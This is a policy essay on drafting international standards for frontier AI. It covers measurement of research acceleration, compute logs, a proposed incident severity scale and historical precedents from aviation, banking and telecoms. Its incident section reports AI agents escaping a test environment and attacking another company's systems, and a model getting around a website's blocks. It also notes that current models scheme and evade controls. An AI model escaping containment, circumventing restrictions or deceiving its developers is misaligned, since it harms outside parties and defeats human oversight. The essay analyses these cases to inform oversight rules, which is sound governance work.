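The speed-up itself is closer to what governments want to know. METR studied it at Anthropic with unusually deep access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main conclusion that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research, but with less certainty.

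That range is too wide to base a rule on. If a law required a pause once AI had doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic might have reached the limit or be well short of it. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so a standard that relied on published results would miss part of the acceleration.

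Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and state which ones rested on redacted evidence. This is a decent compromise for a single report, but an international standard would need evaluators who can see the same kind of evidence at every company, or the results would not be comparable.

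Computing power may be the easiest of the three to audit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the chip-hours, user, model and data for every job on its chips, then publish the share of that computing that goes to capabilities research. In the paper's example, the share is 66% without pacing and 20% with it. Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The same logs could help check Amodei's proposed waiting period, because they would record which model a research team was using.

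The weak point is deciding what counts as safety work. A project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either safety work or product improvement, and a company under a cap would have a strong incentive to call it safety. Compute is also an input, so a company that found a much better algorithm could progress faster while reporting a smaller share of compute.

### How serious an incident is

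Existing rules mostly grade incidents by the harm they cause. California's law treats loss of control over a frontier model as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer, except in tests designed to provoke deception. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody and began in a test, so a company could argue that it had nothing to report. The EU's code of practice is better because it also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

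Nuclear regulators found a way to grade near misses long ago. The international scale for nuclear events, introduced in 1990, runs from 1 to 7, and an event that releases no radiation can still reach level 3 if almost every safety barrier has failed. A scale for AI could likewise rate harm and loss of control separately and use the higher of the two levels:

| Level | Harm done | Control lost |
|---|---|---|
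| 1 | None, or only to the developer's own systems | One safeguard fails and another stops the model |
| 2 | Outsiders lose data, money or service but can recover | During a permitted task, the model gets past an outsider's restrictions |
| 3 | Serious injury, or major disruption of an essential service | The model leaves the environment meant to contain it and attacks outside systems |
| 4 | Many deaths, or damage nobody can reverse | The developer cannot stop the model |

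On this scale, the Hugging Face incident is a 2 for harm, because the agents compromised another company's systems but caused no known injury or major disruption. It is a 3 for control, because they escaped their test environment and attacked a target nobody had given them, so the overall rating is 3. The Australian Medicare case would be a 2, because the model got around a website's blocks during ordinary research and did no apparent harm. That ordering seems right, but two cases are too few to test the scale well.

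Harder cases would depend on facts that only the developer has at first, such as how long the agents were loose and whether staff could have stopped them sooner. METR has published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face case, so outsiders can reconstruct at least some of this if they get the records. An incident standard should therefore specify which logs a developer must keep and for how long, because without them the severity level would rest only on the company's own judgment.

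### What a committee could write now

Incident reporting is the part of a frontier AI standard closest to ready. Within months, a committee could agree on a common form, a list of records to keep and a provisional severity scale, then revise the scale as cases come in. Even an imperfect scale would let the Australian and US governments recognize when they were discussing the same kind of event.

Rules for counting compute are nearly as far along, although regulators still have to settle how to treat distillation and synthetic data. A committee could also standardise how testers report capability tests, and neither standard would require agreement on how much capability is too much. OpenAI already wants assessors to disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Based on the joint exercises, reports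 should probably also include the language used, the exact prompts and the definition of a pass.

A few companies should try out logs of computing use before anyone makes them a standard. Researchers are still working out how to set a pass mark for dangerous capability, how to set a legal limit on research speed-up, and how to design a test that a model cannot recognize as a test.

Governments may have to set thresholds before researchers solve these measurement problems. They could account for the uncertainty by applying a duty whenever the upper end of a model's confidence interval crosses the threshold. Opus 4.6 would have crossed a 24-hour threshold because the upper end of its interval was 66 hours, even though its central estimate was 12. Some developers would face duties that their models did not warrant. But a developer who thought the result unfair could pay for more and better tests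 to narrow the interval, which would give the companies with the most money a reason to improve the measurements.

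## Do the arguments for acting fast and for leading hold?

A government that sets a threshold before anyone can measure it well assumes that a rough rule now is better than a good one later. OpenAI openly makes that assumption, and it also wants the United States to lead the work. These are separate arguments, since a government could agree that standards are urgent but want ISO to write them, or accept American leadership but see no need to hurry.

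### The argument for speed

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. AI capabilities grow faster than institutions can write rules for them.
2. The first standards tend to stay in place, so those who wait inherit someone else's.
3. Governments that wait for an accident write worse rules than governments that act before one.
4. Governments and developers should therefore agree on standards now, even imperfect ones.

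Lehane comes close to this when he describes "a closing window to establish durable safeguards". He took the image from his colleague Greg Brockman, who wrote that defenders have a limited time to use frontier AI to strengthen critical systems before attackers have equally good tools. Lehane accepts that no first step will be perfect, but thinks waiting too long is the greater risk.

If early standards are hard to replace, the mistakes in them are hard to correct too, which weakens the case for acting fast. Adopting an imperfect standard quickly makes sense only if someone can correct it later at a reasonable cost.

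### Ten doublings

AI capabilities could advance a long way while a committee drafts a standard. Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimate that the time horizon of the best models, the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate, doubles about every 3.6 months. A formal standard on a contested subject takes around 36 months. At that rate, task length would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold, before the standard was finished. If the standard took 18 months, task length would double five times, growing 32-fold, so halving the drafting time would reduce the growth by much more than half.

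If this trend continued, the best public models would go from 27 hours now to 864 hours in 18 months, about five months of full-time work for one person. In 36 months they would reach about 27,600 hours, or roughly 14 years of work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's estimate in March 2025) | 6-fold | 35-fold |
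| 3.6 months (METR's estimate in November 2026) | 32-fold | About 1,000-fold |
| 1.8 months (if the pace doubled again) | About 1,000-fold | About 1,000,000-fold |

The calculation assumes a constant rate, but the rate has changed. METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the horizon would have grown about sevenfold over the next 20 months. It grew from about one hour to 27 hours, although METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

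The pace could rise again. Mowshowitz notes that METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even a standard that took 18 months to develop would then arrive too late. But Cotra herself calls the extrapolation naive, and shortages of chips, electricity or good training problems could equally slow progress.

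The timeline also depends on what counts as success. Horizons at 80% reliability are about a fifth as long as those at 50%. That gap is a little over two doublings, so requiring 80% reliability would add about eight months at the current pace.

The tasks also may not resemble the work that people worry about. In METR's first paper, models did much worse on less structured tasks. Newsroom America attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer and harder to apply to work like choosing a research direction.

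The measurements are sparse for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) said that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The length of a 14-year task would also have to be estimated, because nobody will time a person on one. A thousandfold increase in task length also doesn't mean a thousandfold increase in danger.

The thousandfold figure is therefore a poor forecast, but the argument holds without it. Even METR's old, slower rate gives 35-fold growth in three years, which is more than enough to make a committee's tests outdated.

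The arithmetic does not show that every institution is this slow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for treaties and other agreements, cites the view that national AI institutes could write standards faster than the ISO and IEC committee because of their expertise, though others might see those standards as less legitimate. That is an argument for letting the institutes draft standards as well as for acting fast.

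### Does it help to name a method instead of a level?

A threshold chosen to identify the leading models soon becomes outdated. If a committee decided today that a 100-hour horizon marked a frontier model, the best models would pass it in about seven months. By the time the definition was published, it might cover dozens of ordinary products.

A limit based on harm stays valid much longer. If a model is too risky to release because it gives a novice real help with a dangerous virus, it will still be too risky when every developer can build one like it. The test for such help may need replacing, because developers will find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, but the limit can stay the same.

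Standards that specify a method are less prone to becoming outdated. A requirement to report a model's time horizon with its confidence interval works whether the horizon is 27 hours or 200, but it stops working when testers can no longer find people to do the tasks for comparison. Requirements that involve no test, such as keeping logs of what agents did, last longest.

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, drafters must either revise specific requirements as fast as the technology changes or use phrases such as "state-of-the-art" that give an auditor very little guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 avoided going out of date largely by using such phrases.

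The sensible compromise is to split the text into a stable part, which would set out the duties and the general method, and an annex of tests and levels, which a small technical group could revise every few months. That group would then have most of the power, so governments would need a say in choosing its members.

### What can go wrong with an early standard

One objection to acting fast is that the science is too young. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) addresses this objection in research into the internal workings of models. Critics say early standards could discourage exploration, and that new techniques will soon replace those a committee picks. The paper replies that researchers can begin with open discussion and changing drafts, that general approaches outlast particular techniques, and that a field left without standards may become too varied to organise later.

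This answer works well for guidelines among researchers but less well for a rule with penalties, because a company needs to know which draft it must obey. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the alignment of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. A detailed safety standard written in 2023 might have been of little use for the same reason. This objection is much weaker now, because today's models scheme and evade controls in ways that researchers can study.

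Another objection is that standards freeze bad practice. The history of the internet shows both this danger and the danger of waiting. From the late 1970s ISO worked on OSI, an official set of network protocols, while American researchers built and ran a simpler set, TCP/IP. The US government told its agencies to buy OSI products from 1990, then gave up a few years later because nearly everyone was using TCP/IP. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) use this case to show that working products become the standard when formal bodies are slow, but they also think speed alone is not enough. TCP/IP had almost no security built in, and engineers have been adding it ever since.

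Early standards tend to stay in use, which supports part of the argument for speed. But TCP/IP won because it worked and people could try it. A standard that a committee rushed out before anyone had tested it would be more like OSI.

The third worry is box-ticking. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, looks at ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's environmental effects. By 2017 companies held more than 360,000 certificates to it in 171 countries, and certifying one site could cost over $100,000. Cihon credits it with spreading better practices to middling firms, but says it clearly did not solve the larger environmental problems. That is a respectable result for a voluntary standard, but improving middling firms may help less with frontier AI, because much of the danger comes from the few leading companies, which are already better than most at handling paperwork.

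### Do accidents produce worse rules?

The history of safety standards gives less support to the argument for speed. OpenAI has compared AI standards to building codes and fire standards, but people often wrote those after fires. The Triangle factory fire in New York killed 146 workers in 1911 and made it politically possible to pass good laws on safety and working conditions. The state passed dozens of them within three years, and other states copied them.

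Rules written after accidents can also cause harm. The *Titanic* carried too few lifeboats for everyone on board, and after it sank, American law began to require more of them. In 1915 the *Eastland*, an already unstable excursion ship, took on extra boats and rafts and soon afterward rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. The historian George Hilton blamed the added weight.

Accidents, then, do not reliably make rules worse. The better reason to act first is that an accident's victims don't benefit from the rules that follow it, and some AI accidents might be too large to recover from. The distinction between acting before and after an accident is also a bit artificial in 2026, since OpenAI's September proposal and Amodei's plan both came after the Hugging Face incident. That incident did fairly little harm compared with other accidents, and it would be a waste not to use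 it to improve the rules.

### The argument for American leadership

This argument also has three premises:

1. The United States has most of the leading developers and much of the expertise.
2. The country that leads the drafting gets its values built into the standards.
3. Its companies gain markets, because they already meet the standards that others must adopt.
4. The United States should therefore lead.

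An argument for American leadership has to persuade the governments that would follow, and only the point about expertise gives them a reason to agree. Giving American values and companies an advantage is a reason for the United States to lead, but it also gives France or China a reason to object.

In July, Altman proposed an American-led forum in a *Financial Times* article that SiliconANGLE (2026) summarises. The forum would set standards, give impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". He also wanted it to restrain the laboratories and the commercial pressure to race. Amodei's coalition would similarly offer chips. Altman's offer gives followers a reason to join, but it also puts a good deal of pressure on those who would rather not.

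The claim about markets has some support. Cihon notes that American machine tool makers took little part in international standards and declined sharply, while German and Italian makers took part and stayed strong. American firms had other troubles, including Japanese competition, so standards probably explain only some of the difference. Companies also earn royalties when a standard includes their patents. Cihon cites an estimate that Qualcomm, an American chip designer, owned about 15% of the patents for 5G mobile networks and Chinese companies about 10%. A test for dangerous capabilities would involve few patents, so an AI safety standard would probably earn whoever led it much less money than 5G did.

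Cihon also distinguishes network standards from enforced standards, which helps to explain when leadership works. Everyone gains by following the same network standard, such as the size of a shipping container, so nobody has to enforce it once it exists. An enforced standard, such as a pollution limit, imposes a burden that each company would like to avoid while its rivals bear it. Common test methods for AI are mostly network standards, because a developer would rather run one test than ten. Limits on what developers may release are enforced standards, so expertise alone is not enough to lead on them.

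### Civil aviation

In November 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago, at the invitation of the United States, to agree on rules for civil aviation. Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes, while the United States, which expected its airlines to do well, wanted open competition. The delegates failed to settle this and left routes to deals between pairs of countries, but they agreed on a convention and a permanent body for technical standards, now the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

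ICAO's council, which the member states elect, adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A country that departs from a standard must tell the others how its rules differ. Countries must also accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crews if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. An aircraft that can't land abroad is of little use to airlines, so most governments had a strong reason to join, though the Soviet Union didn't do so until 1970.

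The talks took only five weeks, partly because the delegates could build on 25 years of airline experience and a 1919 treaty. Frontier AI has no comparable record of settled practice.

The United States uses its power to help enforce ICAO's standards. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated whether other countries' regulators meet them, and a poor rating stops a country's airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico had such a rating from May 2021 to September 2023. The leading country is enforcing standards that many countries adopted, which others can accept more easily than enforcement of its own standards.

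Aviation also shows that a leading regulator can lose other countries' trust. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft first, and the FAA was among the last major regulators to do so. European regulators then insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. If CAISI vouched for an American model that later caused serious harm abroad, other governments would probably react the same way.

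### Bank capital

Bank capital is a closer precedent for an AI threshold because it is costly to hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and a bank that holds less of it can usually earn more in good years.

Central banks from a group of rich countries founded the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of Herstatt, a German bank, caused losses abroad. The committee had no common capital rule for its first 14 years. In 1983 Congress told American regulators to make their banks hold more capital, and the banks complained that Japanese rivals with little capital would undercut them. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint rule. Other countries faced the possibility that it would be applied to their banks in New York and London, and Japan soon agreed to terms. In July 1988 the committee agreed that international banks should hold capital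 worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule, and most of them had no part in writing it.

American leadership worked here because regulators had already imposed requirements on their own banks and controlled access to a market that everyone wanted to enter. But the rule required the same capital for a loan to a sound company as for one to a shaky company, which encouraged banks to make riskier loans. In 2004 the committee let large banks use their own models to estimate risk, and many then needed less capital for mortgages. The committee raised the requirements only after the 2008 crisis. This history is a reason for caution about letting AI developers assess their own models.

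The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009 to coordinate repairs to the financial system. The FSB relies on reviews by other members and cannot compel anyone, so countries keep their authority, as OpenAI's comparison suggests. It also asked countries to prepare plans for winding up large banks safely. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities set aside the plan for winding it up and arranged a hurried sale to UBS. A government that keeps full authority may ignore a standard it agreed to in an emergency.

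### GSM and later mobile standards

European telephone authorities began work on GSM, a common digital standard for mobile phones, in 1982. Networks at the time often could not serve a phone from the next country. In September 1987, operators from 13 countries signed an agreement to build GSM networks by 1991, and a Finnish network carried the first call in July 1991. Although GSM took nine years, it succeeded, largely because the operators had committed to buying it, which gave manufacturers a market before the equipment existed. Nokia and Ericsson profited greatly from it, and most of the world adopted the standard.

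American regulators let operators choose their own technology, and several incompatible systems competed, so customers had phones that worked on one network and not another. But one of the American systems, developed by Qualcomm, made better use of the radio spectrum, and both main versions of the next generation, 3G, used its approach. A split can therefore inconvenience customers and still lead to a better standard later. Europe and the United States went on to use incompatible 3G systems, and LTE, the 4G standard, had to compete with a rival before it dominated. Cihon observes that the savings from one large global market pushed companies towards a single standard for 5G.

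Those savings will do less for AI safety. Phones built to different standards can't connect to each other, but AI models can work well even if they passed different safety tests. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) warns of fragmentation and presents international standards as a possible way to bridge differences between national laws. Fragmentation is a serious concern for companies that sell worldwide. For safety, some variety in the tests may be useful, because one laboratory can find what another missed.

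GSM also shows that a standard can lock in bad practice. European governments disagreed in the 1980s about how strong phone encryption should be, and the main cipher they ended up with was weak. Researchers published the means to break it in 2009, when many networks still relied on it.

### China's WAPI

Wi-Fi's original security method, WEP, turned out in 2001 to be badly flawed. China responded with its own standard, WAPI, in 2003 and planned to make it compulsory for wireless equipment from June 2004. It gave the encryption details to only eleven Chinese companies, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work through possible competitors. The United States protested, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement. ISO later rejected WAPI as an international standard. China submitted it again in 2010 and withdrew it the following year.

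China had a large market and a legitimate complaint about security when it promoted WAPI. It failed because it had made its own firms the gatekeepers and kept part of the standard secret, while equipment makers elsewhere already had a large business in ordinary Wi-Fi. Other countries could reasonably fear that American standards would be another WAPI, because CAISI has orders to secure American dominance of AI standards and some of the evidence for American tests would be classified. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, also expected industry recommendations to weigh heavily in how the United States coordinates on AI risk with China.

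The rest of the industry handled the flaw in WEP rather well. IEEE's full replacement was not ready, so a trade group began certifying products to part of the draft in 2003. IEEE finished the complete standard in June 2004. This is probably the best model for a fast AI standard. Its developers would publish the parts that work, say that they are temporary, and continue working on the rest. Even so, some networks kept using WEP for years, and thieves who got into the American retailer TJX through one of them stole more than 45 million card numbers.

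### What a leader needs

In banking, the United States regulated its own firms before it asked other countries to follow. In another example from Cihon, American rules restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the manufacturer DuPont then lobbied for a global agreement so that its foreign competitors would face the same limits.

A common objection to strict rules is that they will handicap a country's own companies while other countries stay flexible. *Position* (2026), which favours technical protocols alongside laws, reports this fear. The fear is reasonable, but with bank capital and the ozone layer it led companies under strict national rules to want an international rule. A federal law that bound OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would give them the same motive.

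The United States has plenty to offer or withhold, including chips and access to the best models, but no federal law binds its own developers to a safety threshold. Until one does, American expertise is a good reason for other countries to accept American test methods but a weak reason to accept American limits.

### A first step, a substitute or a delay?

Calls for standards compete with calls for stronger measures. All of the stronger measures need standards to some extent:

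| Measure | What it would do | What it needs from standards |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Slow the growth of capabilities | A way to measure capabilities and safeguards |
| Licensing | Require permission to train or release a model | Tests that an applicant must pass |
| Treaty | Bind governments to common rules | Shared definitions, and a way to verify compliance |
| Ban | Forbid a kind of system altogether | A definition of what is forbidden |

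Cihon sees standards as a first step. In *AI & Global Governance* (2019) he wrote that they could "help erect guardrails" in the international competition over AI. Lehane takes much the same view. Amodei treats them as one part of a larger plan, and puts common safety standards in the same step as limits on the rate of progress.

Others have proposed what could follow the first step. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose extending a system of standards, licensing and liability to the whole world. An international body would certify countries, rather than companies, and members could restrict trade in AI products and chips with countries that failed certification. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a treaty under which AI institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable. Under both proposals, licences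 or audits would check whether standards were met.

A weak first agreement sometimes leads to a stronger one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to little more than research on the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later with binding cuts. But governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992, and global carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half. It helped the ozone treaty that few producers made the chemicals and that substitutes were available. Frontier AI also has few producers, but there is no substitute that they would prefer to sell.

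A limit on the pace of AI development would depend on standards more than most measures would, and standards still might not be enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to cap the risk of existential catastrophe that each company may cause, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk. A company that stayed at that cap for 30 months would run a total risk of about 26%. Assessors also have no agreed way to tell 1% from 3%.

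In the paper's model, extra time reduces the danger only if safety research during that time produces better protection. In one scenario, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows the development path it would have taken anyway. If safety research is productive enough, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, but 13% of the services that AI would have provided over five years are lost. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they suggest that a standard for pacing should consider what companies achieve with the extra time as well as how long they wait.

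Londono of the Cato Institute, who welcomed the White House accord, comes closest to treating standards as a substitute for regulation. The ICC takes a milder position and wants governments to set the goals in law and use standards for the technical detail. That division of labour is common and works well when the law exists, but the accord is not backed by any law.

Supporters of a ban think standards do not go far enough. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Even a ban would need an agreed test of "safely" before anyone could lift it. OpenAI takes a milder position. Constantin quotes it as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it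 can be done safely", but the company's proposed standards would not stop a developer who disagreed.

The suspicion that such efforts are a delaying tactic is older than the current debate. In 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had helped write the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, accused the industry of cultivating ethical debates to put off effective regulation. A critic could say the same of standards. In February 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said it was important to have public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. In September 2026 Lehane was still asking for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

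That record shows that a company can ask for a standard for years while giving up very little. It doesn't prove bad faith, because the measurements were not good enough in 2023 and are only partly good enough now. The wait becomes harmful when lawmakers delay a binding rule until the standard is ready, as the EU partly did with its high-risk rules. A legislature can avoid this by writing a crude default into the law, such as a compute threshold and a compulsory outside test, that applies until a better standard replaces it. Developers who dislike the default would then have a good reason to help finish the standard quickly.
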